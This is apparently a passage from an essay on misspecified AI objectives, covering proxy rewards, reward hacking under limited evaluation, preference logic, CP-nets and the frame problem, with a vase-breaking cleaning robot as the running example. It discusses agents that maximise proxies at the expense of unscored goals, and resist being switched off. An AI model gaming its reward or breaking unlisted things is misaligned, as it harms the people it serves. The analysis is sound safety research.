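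Overweighting something minor can do as much harm as underweighting something important. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy reward is correct everywhere except in one intermediate state before the real goal, where it is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying in the intermediate state therefore gives a higher average reward, so an agent that maximises the proxy never leaves it.

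### Holding attributes fixed, and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within the model, separately and together. For these results, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave, C is convex, and both are twice differentiable.

One remedy is to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. By Proposition 2, if the proxy is the true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at those values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is safe but sometimes useless. If the recommender has to keep diversity and well-being at 7, they take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, and the system is already doing the best it can with the other two. It stays at 16. Had it started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with 48 units idle, it could have gone to (5, 5, 5, 5) and raised utility from 12 to 20. (Side-effect penalties are a practical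 attempt at this remedy, for variables that nobody has listed.)

The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the person can react. The most a person can guarantee against such a robot is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

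Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to benefit the mentioned ones and doesn't waste the resources this frees. By Theorem 3, the proxy for this robot should mention the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, provided that those sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest. Any increase in the proxy then also increases utility within some neighbourhood of the starting state. Proposition 4 extends this guarantee to repeated updates of the proxy, if the robot moves slowly enough to stay inside each neighbourhood until the next update.

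Sensitivity in the recommender is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so by Theorem 3, a + b is the right objective to reward, even though it eventually does harm. It remains right until the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 1/10 and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. Switching the system off at that point would keep the full 20.

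Proposition 5 shows that the two remedies combined converge on the best outcome, which neither guarantees alone. At each update, the person mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. The recommender needs two rounds. The first trades diversity for revenue, going from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raising utility to 18. The second trades well-being for engagement and reaches (5, 5, 5, 5).

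Neth objects that choosing the right attributes at each step requires the person to measure all of them and how much each one matters, but people usually use a proxy because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests running the proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that may be hard to get because the harm may appear late or have some other cause. The robot also has to let people switch it off.

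### How much depends on the assumptions

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. In one respect it is too weak, because the lower limits on the variables may prevent any harm. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither variable can go below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The robot always ends near (4.25, 0), which is worse than a start at (3, 3) but slightly better than one at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases.

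In another respect compactness is too strong, because it fails for any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some number, then every state that satisfies the constraint is at least that good, and those states extend without limit once the floors are ignored. Yet Neth can map x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. The robot then behaves exactly as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

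Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds when some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This result is closer to what a designer needs to know, and it depends only on the ranking of states.

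Actual Balance still misses some failures. The recommender doesn't satisfy it, because a state with no diversity can have a utility of 17.3, which is more than the starting 16. The system's utility still falls to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. A looser condition would cover this case and be enough for Theorem 1. It requires only that the starting state be better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their floors.

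The most important assumption is that every attribute competes for the same budget, because the exchange argument fails without it. The vase competes with the floor if protecting it takes time that the robot could spend mopping. If the vase is on a high shelf, protecting it takes no time from mopping, and the robot would gain nothing by breaking it. Some attributes also rise together. Mopping may make the kitchen more hygienic as well as cleaner, so optimising for a clean floor would also improve hygiene, even if no objective mentions it.

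Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, examine this in a related model, which builds on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which an evaluator scores. Let wᵢ be the true weight on quality i, rᵢ the evaluator's weight on it, and λ the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, with the true objective driving the rest. The agent then acts on these weights:

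$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluator scores } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Unscored qualities get less effort than they should. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluator gives the scored one its correct weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With λ = 1/2, the unscored quality gets 20% of the effort instead of half. This effect is much milder than the one in Theorem 1, because the agent partly pursues the true objective. As λ approaches 1, the unscored quality's share approaches zero.

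Wang and Huang accept that an unscored quality can benefit from effort spent on a scored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with all the scored ones. That seems right for moderate effort, but correlations can also fail when optimisation is strong. A robot that can't get a floor any cleaner by mopping might turn to strong bleach, which makes the floor cleaner but the air worse.

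Wang and Huang are also pessimistic about giving agents more tools. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools therefore covers a shrinking share of these qualities. The argument depends heavily on how many pairs need separate checks. Wang and Huang assume, without measuring it, that the proportion doesn't fall as tools are added.

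Disaster can also happen without scarcity. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a model with no competing attributes. Their agent knows which outcomes it can bring about and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The designer writes the objective without knowing which outcomes will be available, so the objective has to identify a good one in every situation that might arise. If nearly all outcomes are bad and the objective carries no information about the available ones, the agent's choice is little better than a random draw from them. Choosing actions at random is much safer, because an agent that doesn't know what it is doing rarely changes the world much.

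Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information the proxy must contain about the true reward, if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold V:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(V \,\|\, v)$$

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and v, which is usually tiny, measures how well an agent does when it optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easily manageable. But the minimum is inversely proportional to p, so with p = 10⁻¹⁵ it is about 290 terabytes. It also grows as v shrinks, though much more slowly. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying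 a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is unlikely to be achievable.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people who learn to protect a vase in one room can apply that lesson in other rooms. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of bits would remain huge if the outcomes in a group are all achievable or all out of reach. That condition seems doubtful for broad groups, because a capable robot can almost always bring about some outcome in which the vase is intact, even if most particular outcomes of that kind are impossible.

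Limiting the agent's optimisation also helps in this model. Marklund and colleagues penalise the agent for moving away from a harmless default policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, optimising even an objective with very little information can then do better than the default. The proof shows that a suitable objective and penalty strength exist, but the designer still has to find them.

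## Ceteris paribus preferences: comparing outcomes only when all else is equal

The indifferent extension ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs its author never thought about. A more modest reading of the same objective ranks two outcomes only if they agree on all its outside variables. With y for the variables a component covers and z for the others,

$$(y, z) \succeq (y', z') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad z = z' \text{ and } u(y) \ge u(y')$$

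Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". On this reading, the cleaning objective ranks a floor at 9 above a floor at 7 only when the dinner and the vase are the same in both outcomes. If the vase is intact in one outcome and broken in the other, the objective does not rank them.

People often mean their preferences to apply only when all else is equal. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price.

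### Von Wright's rule

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of such preferences in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists its five principles, of which the last, amplification, covers whatever a preference leaves out. Suppose someone prefers p to q, and r is a state of affairs that neither p nor q mentions. Then

$$(p > q) \leftrightarrow \big[(p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r)\big] \wedge \big[(p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r)\big]$$

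If you prefer p to q, all else being equal, you must prefer p whether another proposition r holds in both cases or in neither. Van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) illustrate this rule with rainwear in *Everything else being equal*. If you would rather lose your umbrella than your raincoat, that preference should hold whether or not you have also lost your boots. But it doesn't follow that you would rather lose the umbrella and the boots than the raincoat alone.

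Amplification still assumes that no outside variable ever reverses the preference. The kitchen fire is a counterexample. Solvent cleans better than water, so a ceteris paribus cleaning objective ranks solvent above water whenever the cooking method is the same in both outcomes, even if that method is a gas flame. Such an objective no longer treats outside variables as worthless, but it can still get interactions wrong.

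Van Benthem and colleagues make the list of things to hold equal part of the preference itself. A longer list leaves fewer pairs of outcomes to compare. They also distinguish "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white may not want the red if it is poisoned. Under the second reading, this is an exception to the preference rather than a counterexample.

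### What it means to have a goal

Early planning programs worked towards goals, conditions that an outcome either meets or doesn't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what a goal implies about preferences. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Ranking every outcome with bananas above every outcome without them would be too strong, because the monkey might wait a very long time for the bananas or slip on a peel while getting them.

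With several goals, this strong reading makes nearly all outcomes equal. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of jobs. Suppose every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. Then a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid one with short hours by the first rule, and at most as good by the second, so the two are equal. With any number of goals, the same argument leaves at most three ranks: outcomes that meet every goal, outcomes that meet none, and everything in between. A person who would accept long hours for more money can't add that preference without contradiction.

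Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal as a condition that is at least as good to meet as to miss when everything else is held fixed. A set of goals alone ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if the first meets every goal that the second meets and the two agree on everything the goals don't cover. This divides the outcomes into separate blocks, one for each state of the uncovered variables, with no rankings between blocks.

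Under this definition, two designers with the same preferences can end up with different goals if they describe the world with different variables. Suppose you want to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather. If the variables are "raincoat" and "rain", wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. If the variables are instead "raincoat", "raincoat in dry weather" and "no raincoat in dry weather", putting on the coat in dry weather changes all three, so you can't change the first while holding the other two fixed. The only comparisons left are in the rain, where you prefer the coat, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal.

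### The robot's three plans

Careful and Wait differ in both the meal and the floor, so neither of the robot's objectives ranks them directly. But they can be compared through an intermediate outcome in which the meal is 7, the floor is still 3 and the vase is intact. The cooking objective ranks this outcome above Wait, since only the meal has improved. The cleaning objective ranks Careful above the intermediate outcome, since only the floor has improved, so Careful ranks above Wait.

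The designer has to include the intermediate outcome among the outcomes, even if the robot has no plan that leads to it. In Doyle and Wellman's example of what can go wrong otherwise, taller is better, thinner is better, and the short people in some population are exactly the fat ones. A short, fat person is then worst on both counts but can't be ranked against anyone, because nobody else has the same height or the same weight. Adding an imaginary short, trim person makes the comparison possible, because that person ranks above the short, fat one and below a tall, trim one.

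No chain connects Careful to Fast. Each link leaves the vase as it was, so a chain that starts with an intact vase ends with one. For the same reason, Fast and Wait are not ranked against each other, even though their sums are 16 and 3.

This reading also discards the weights. Even when the vase is intact in both outcomes, it can't rank a meal of 7 with a floor of 3 against a meal of 5 with a floor of 9, because each is better on one variable. A designer who trusts the weights can keep them by comparing m + f between outcomes that leave the vase in the same state. Careful then beats Wait directly, by 14 to 3, but Fast still can't be ranked against either.

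### CP-nets

Boutilier and colleagues' conditional preference networks (CP-nets) allow a preference about one variable to depend on others. A person names the "parents" of each variable, which are the other variables that affect which of its values the person prefers. The person then ranks the variable's values for each combination of parent values, all else being equal.

In their small example, someone prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is the parent of wine. The four possible dinners then rank as follows:

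- Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, by the preference for white with fish.
- Fish soup with red beats vegetable soup with red, by the preference for fish soup.
- Vegetable soup with red beats vegetable soup with white, by the preference for red with vegetables.

Each step changes only one course, yet together the steps rank all four dinners. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, so the soup matters more than the wine, although the person never said so. This happens because the wine preference reverses with the soup. Had the person preferred white wine with either soup, fish soup with red and vegetable soup with white would have stayed unranked.

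If the arrows from parents to children form no loops, at least one complete ranking always fits the net. The best outcome is easy to find by setting the parents to their best values, then their children, and so on down. This is little help to a robot if none of its plans leads to that ideal outcome, with both scores at 10 and the vase intact. It has to compare the outcomes it can reach, and *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that comparing two outcomes is NP-hard even without loops, so probably no method is fast in every case.

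Representing the fire risk requires a loop in the net, because the better cleaning liquid depends on the cooking method and the better cooking method depends on the liquid. Boutilier and colleagues point out that some nets with loops are consistent and others aren't. This one is consistent, but it leaves two candidates for best, the flame with water and the cold dinner with solvent, without ranking them. The designer could instead treat cooking method and liquid as one variable and rank all four combinations, but as with the loop, someone would have to know about the fire risk.

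Recording indifference in a CP-net can also create a contradiction. Suppose someone is indifferent, all else equal, between eating indoors and outdoors, but prefers soup to salad indoors and salad to soup outdoors. Soup indoors is then better than salad indoors, which is as good as salad outdoors. Salad outdoors is better than soup outdoors, which is as good as soup indoors, so soup indoors is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no ranking fits preferences of this form. An author who records "makes no difference" for a variable can therefore contradict another author whose preferences depend on it. Leaving indoors and outdoors unranked avoids the contradiction.

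### Unranked is not the same as equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats two options as incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. The usual way to tell incomparable options from equally good ones is to improve one option slightly. If A and B are equally good, a slightly better version of A must be better than B, so if it isn't, A and B were not equally good.

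*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses careers in accounting and skydiving. Someone who finds neither career better might still feel that way after learning that the accounting job pays slightly more. Chang concludes that such careers can be comparable in a fourth way, "on a par". Other philosophers think they are incomparable, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case. The robot's designer doesn't need to decide between these views, because the careers aren't simply tied under any of them.

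If Careful left the floor at 8 instead of 7, the improved plan would beat the original. It would also beat Fast if the original and Fast were tied, but on the ceteris paribus reading it doesn't beat Fast, because the vase still differs. If an intact vase were worth exactly 2 points, Careful and Fast would tie at 16, and the slightest improvement to either would make it the better plan. A robot that mistook a missing ranking for a tie would therefore be willing to break the vase to gain a tenth of a point.

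Early preference logic already had both notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on preference logic describes two systems that Sören Halldén published in 1957. In one, two things are equally good if neither is better than the other, so a missing ranking counts as a tie. In the other, they are equally good only if both compare the same way with every third thing. To apply the small-improvement test, we look for a third thing that compares differently with each of them.

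### Merging rankings that have gaps

One way to merge several CP-nets is to treat each one as a voter. In *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging*, Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno (2021) object that the result may include preferences that conflict with a given user's own, and that most voting rules have little meaning with only two voters. Their method keeps all the preferences in one net and adds those from another that don't conflict with them.

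In a version of their example with dishes in place of letters, a user ranks soup above pasta above rice, and the second net ranks pizza, rice, curry, soup and pasta from best to worst. The method puts pizza at the top of the user's list because the second net ranks it above all three of the user's dishes. It leaves curry out because curry would have to go below rice but above soup, and the user already ranks soup above rice.

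The method is harder to justify when the second net doesn't settle where a new dish ranks. If that net ranks only pizza above pasta and pasta above rice, then pizza and soup both belong above pasta, but neither net compares them with each other. Henckens and colleagues' algorithm records them as equally good, so a slightly better soup would beat pizza even though nobody has compared the two.

Borrowing a preference about the vase wouldn't be enough for the robot either. Suppose the designer adds "an intact vase is better than a broken one, all else equal" from a neighbour's net. Fast still has the cleaner floor and Careful has the intact vase, so the two remain unranked. To rank them, the robot also needs a measure of how much floor cleanliness an intact vase is worth.

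Danan and colleagues represent an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions. One option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. For the cooking objective, the set contains every function of the form m + g(f, v), where v is the state of the vase and g can be anything. For the cleaning objective, it contains every function f + h(m, v). The merged utility is then a weighted sum that takes one function from each set. Choosing m + pv from the first and f from the second gives

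$$m + f + pv$$

for any value of p at all. This is a real gain over indifference. If both components are indifferent to the vase, Harsanyi's theorem forces p to be zero. If they leave it unranked, the generalised theorem permits any p.

The merged ranking can be more or less complete than its components, depending on how wide the merged set is. If the designer is sure only that p lies between 3 and 10, Careful scores from 17 to 24 and beats Fast's 16 on every function. If p lies between 0 and 1, Fast wins on every function. If p lies between 0 and 5, the two cannot be ranked. A designer can therefore express a rough idea of what a vase is worth without inventing an exact number.

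*Aggregating incomplete pairwise preferences by weight* also distinguishes gaps in the preferences themselves from gaps in our knowledge of complete preferences. The household almost certainly has a view about its vase, so the robot's gap is mostly in its knowledge, and asking could fill it. Asking wouldn't help with someone who can't rank accounting against skydiving.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

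Armstrong wanted to build a complete utility function for a person out of small fragments, and went through three definitions of a fragment. In *Partial preferences and models*, a fragment has foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which the person isn't. For two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, it ranks (y⁺, z) above (y⁻, z) for every background z. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home can ignore the GDP of Sweden and the distance to the Voyager 2 spacecraft. Armstrong adds that these are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since the distance to Voyager 2 would matter if it were about to land on the person's head.

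This definition compares only two foreground values, so it can't express "the more people smile, the better". Armstrong replaced it with preorders. A preorder is any ranking in which every world is at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c. It may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. In the smiling example, worlds with the same background are ranked by how many people smile, with more smiling people ranked higher, and worlds with different backgrounds are not ranked against each other.

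But preorders allow too much. They can even be circular, as in Armstrong's example of Australian cities that get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Turning an arbitrary preorder into numbers also required a complicated optimisation.

The third version uses a map that takes a world to a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one fewer person. Applying the map repeatedly produces a chain, and the number of steps between two worlds measures how much better one is than the other. A village's chain can stop earlier than a civilisation's. Unlike a general preorder, the map produces only simple chains and cycles, so measuring the difference between two worlds in a chain takes no optimisation.

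### From fragments to numbers

A chain gives differences in utility between its own worlds. To give each world a single number, Armstrong first tried adding up indifferent extensions. The counterexample in *Toy model piece 5* has five preferences of equal weight: A over C, A over B, B over C, B over D, and B over E. Each adds half a point to the preferred world and subtracts half a point from the other.

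| Option | A over C | A over B | B over C | B over D | B over E | Sum | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ⅔ |
| B | 0 | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| C | −½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −⅔ |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ | −1 |

A and B tie at 1, and adding a preference for B over some new option F would put B above A. The designer could try to fix this by asking how A compares with D and E. But Armstrong points out that the person may rank A above D only because they prefer A to B and B to D, in which case the answer adds no new information.

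The distance from A to C is also wrong. The preferences for A over B and B over C alone would put A one point above C. Adding the preference for A over C, which already follows from those two, doubles the gap to two points.

Armstrong's repair is to read each preference as a target for the difference between two utilities, and to leave every other difference alone. A preference of weight 1 sets a target of 1. The utilities should then miss the targets by as little as possible, so they minimise

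$$(U_A - U_C - 1)^2 + (U_A - U_B - 1)^2 + (U_B - U_C - 1)^2 + (U_B - U_D - 1)^2 + (U_B - U_E - 1)^2$$

Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing, so set U_B = 0. D and E appear in one term each, and setting both to −1 makes those terms zero. For A and C, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$2U_A - U_C = 2, \qquad 2U_C - U_A = -2$$

and the solution is U_A = ⅔ and U_C = −⅔.

A is now above B, and B is halfway between A and C. The gap from A to C is 4/3. It would be 1 if the person had stated only A over C, and 2 if they had stated only A over B and B over C. The three targets can't all be met, because gaps of 1 from A to B and from B to C add up to 2, while the target from A to C is also 1. The solution misses each target by 1/3. A further preference for B over F would put F at −1 and leave A and B unchanged.

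With unequal weights, a preference's weight sets both the target difference and how much the preference counts when targets conflict. Armstrong argues that the two generally go together in people, so someone who prefers H to G only slightly doesn't much mind if the order comes out wrong. That seems doubtful as a rule, since a person can be certain that one brand of tea is slightly better than another.

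### When nothing links two groups

Least squares can't place two groups of options relative to each other if no chain of preferences links them. If the only preferences are A over C and B over D, the groups are {A, C}, {B, D} and {E}, and moving a whole group up or down doesn't change the squared error. Armstrong gives all groups the same average, reasoning that no information separates them. A and B then get ½, C and D get −½, and E gets 0.

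A commenter on the series objected to an earlier version of this convention. Suppose a person thinks more social connection is better once everyone has food, water and shelter, and also that someone in extreme poverty is better off in a country with a good safety net. The first preference applies only to a group of good worlds and the second only to a group of bad ones, but the convention gives both groups the same average utility. Armstrong replied that a third preference, for having one's needs met over extreme poverty, would fix this, and that each fragment is only one piece of a person's total utility.

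The reply works if someone thinks of the third preference. By definition, nobody has for an uncovered variable, so the vase's value depends on the convention. If the designer lists every combination of meal and floor scores from 0 to 10, once with the vase intact and once with it broken, and keeps m + f within each group, both groups average 10. The vase is then worth nothing, and Fast beats Careful by 2. But if the designer lists only the robot's three plans, Careful and Wait form one group, 11 points apart, and Fast, alone in its group, scores their average. Careful then beats Fast by 5.5.

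Another commenter found the same sensitivity in the earlier version. In the commenter's example, one chain ranked four worlds from A up to D and another ranked three from X up to Z, which gave D a utility of 3 and Z a utility of 2. Adding two copies of X, each slightly worse because a single atom had moved, raised Z to 4 and left D at 3. Armstrong answered that such tiny differences belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. That would keep D above Z, but someone would first have to separate the tiny differences from the important ones.

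### Something has to complete the ranking

Taken literally, a preference that holds "all else equal" ranks almost no outcomes. Cooking uses gas, warms the kitchen and wears out a pan, so Careful and Wait differ in many variables that neither objective covers. Once the designer lists those variables, even Careful no longer ranks above Wait. Doyle and Wellman let the standard for "equal" vary with context, so two outcomes can count as otherwise equal even if one leaves the kitchen slightly warmer. Someone still has to set that standard, and one loose enough to allow for a scratched pan might also allow for a cracked vase.

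If the vase is the only uncovered variable, the ranking rules out Wait but not Careful or Fast. It is consistent with every possible value of p, so it gives no reason to choose one of the remaining plans over the other. Wellman and Doyle accept that goals alone don't always determine a choice, and that a designer who wants them to must specify how strongly the agent should prefer each goal and how the goals interact. For the robot, the designer would only need to specify whether an intact vase is worth more than 2 points.

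Without an answer, the robot needs another rule. It could follow a default plan unless another plan ranks above it. If the default were Wait, the robot would choose Careful, which ranks above Wait, and reject Fast, which doesn't. But if Fast were the default because it was already the household's routine, the robot would keep breaking vases, since Careful doesn't rank above Fast.

Letting the robot pick freely among unranked plans creates a different problem, because a series of permissible switches can leave it with a plan that ranks below the one it started with. Suppose it has settled on the improved version of Careful, with the floor at 8. It may switch to Fast, since neither plan ranks above the other, and then for the same reason to ordinary Careful, with the floor at 7, which ranks below the improved version. The robot can avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and refusing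 any that rank below one of them. That rule would stop the second switch but leave the robot committed to Fast.

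## The frame problem: what may be assumed unchanged when nothing is said

Researchers who wrote early planning programs found a similar gap in their descriptions of actions. A description of mopping might specify that the floor becomes clean, but not whether the vase stays intact. Yet a planner has to assume something about the vase to predict a plan's outcome.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove, from a set of logical premises, that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will talk to the friend. The proof failed because no premise ruled out the caller losing the telephone by opening the phone book. They could add a premise that people keep their telephones while looking things up, but every further action would need more premises of the same kind.

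The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example with two formulas: painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in its new position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. It follows logically that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The missing premises are two "frame axioms", which state that painting an object doesn't change its position and moving it doesn't change its colour.

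Since most actions leave most facts alone, a full description needs roughly one frame axiom for every pair of action and fact. With 100 actions and 100 facts, that makes about 10,000. Brachman and Levesque double the estimate in their lecture slides *Actions* (2005), because an unaffected fact needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. For example, they list using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada among the things that don't change an object's colour.

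### Listing only the changes

STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems, avoids the long list by assuming that an action changes nothing except what its author lists. As Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define it, each action a has a list of facts it makes true, Add(a), and a list of facts it makes false, Del(a). If s is the set of facts that hold beforehand and the action is possible, the facts that hold afterwards are

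$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

If each of 100 actions changes three facts, the author writes 300 entries and no frame axioms. In the household, fast cleaning should add "floor clean" and delete "vase intact". If the author forgets the second entry, the planner will predict that the vase is still intact.

Logicians wanted to state this assumption as a premise that a program could reason with. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article calls it the common sense law of inertia, which says that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But someone who learns that the object was moved into a pot of paint should stop concluding that it kept its colour. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel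 earlier conclusions.

One approach was to label every exception to inertia an abnormality and assume no more abnormalities than the premises require. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a short example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Loading makes the gun loaded, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and no premise gives waiting any effect.

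In the intended version, the gun stays loaded and the person dies. The one abnormality is the death, since the person would otherwise have stayed alive. In another version, the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the person survives, so the one abnormality is the unloading. Neither version's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so the logic allows both, and it doesn't follow that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in three different non-monotonic logics.

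A repair by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham prefers the version in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. The death happens later than the unloading would have, so the rule selects the intended version. Hanks and McDermott point out that even this rule would be wrong if several years passed before the shot, when nobody should assume the gun was still loaded. They conclude that the real theory lies in the choice of what to minimise, which the logic cannot supply. *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, by Lifschitz, describes how a default that Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980 remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it.

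### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a solution that Brachman and Levesque set out in ordinary logic. For each fact F, collect every condition under which an action makes F true, and call it P. Collect every condition under which an action makes F false, and call it N. Then assume that both collections are complete. Writing do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, the successor-state axiom for F is

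$$F(do(a,s)) \equiv P_F(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg N_F(a,s)\big)$$

So F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action didn't make it false. Brachman and Levesque's example is being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if

- the action was dropping it, and it is fragile;
- or the action was exploding a bomb next to it;
- or it was already broken, and the action wasn't repairing it.

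A successor-state axiom lists the actions that affect a fact and covers every other action at once, including an election in Canada. With 100 facts and 100 actions, this takes 100 such axioms, another 100 stating when each action is possible, and some that keep differently named actions distinct. Each successor-state axiom is about as long as its list of actions, which is usually short.

This approach depends on the assumption that the collections are complete. That assumption implies that if an unbroken vase is broken after an action, someone must have dropped it or set off a bomb beside it. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* describes a similar axiom that Andrew Haas proposed in 1987, under which a robot that stops holding an object must have put it down. But another person could have taken the object, and a mop can knock over a vase. A planner using the axiom for "broken" would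 deduce that the vase survives fast cleaning, without marking that conclusion as a guess.

*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) says that such axioms "fully capture a toy domain at best", because nobody can list every way something in the real world might change. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article nevertheless calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Both judgements seem right, because Reiter's method is a compact way to write down a complete list of effects but doesn't help determine whether the list is complete.

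Philosophers have worried more about that second task. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts, and Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. Fodor also questioned whether most things really do stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The law of inertia is plausible only for a sensible choice of variables, and so is any rule that a robot should change as few things as possible.

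### Merging two descriptions of the world

Suppose two people describe what can turn a pot black. One works in a paint shop and lists painting it black. The other works in a kitchen and lists overheating it. Each then completes the description by adding that nothing else turns a pot black. The two completed descriptions contradict each other about a red pot:

| Action | Paint shop's description | Kitchen's description | Effects merged, then completed |
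|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it black | black | not black | black |
| Overheat it | not black | black | black |
| Wash it | not black | not black | not black |

The contradiction comes entirely from the two claims that nothing else has this effect, each of which covers actions its author never considered. Neither author made a mistake about paint or heat. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including those unrelated to paint or heat.

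The remedy is to merge the lists of effects first and then add "nothing else turns a pot black". This is Reiter's procedure applied to the combined list. Brachman and Levesque see an advantage in such a procedure because people need to add only effects, and the procedure can generate the frame axioms from them. If a third author later reports that smoke blackens pots, someone adds that effect to the list and then adds the "nothing else" statement again. Simply adding the effect to the finished axiom would not work, because that axiom already excludes smoke.

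The writers could also have limited their claims to their own trades, so that the paint shop's description covered only what happens in a paint shop. That would prevent the contradiction, but someone would still have to complete the merged description. For example, if the kitchen's list doesn't mention a pot's weight, and the paint shop's claims about weight don't cover ovens, then neither description implies that a pot weighs the same after heating.

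Merging first cannot settle a real disagreement. If one author lists washing as making a pot shiny and another lists it as making the pot dull, the combined collections conflict, which Reiter's method does not allow. Merging first also does not supply an effect that both authors missed.

### A prediction and a norm

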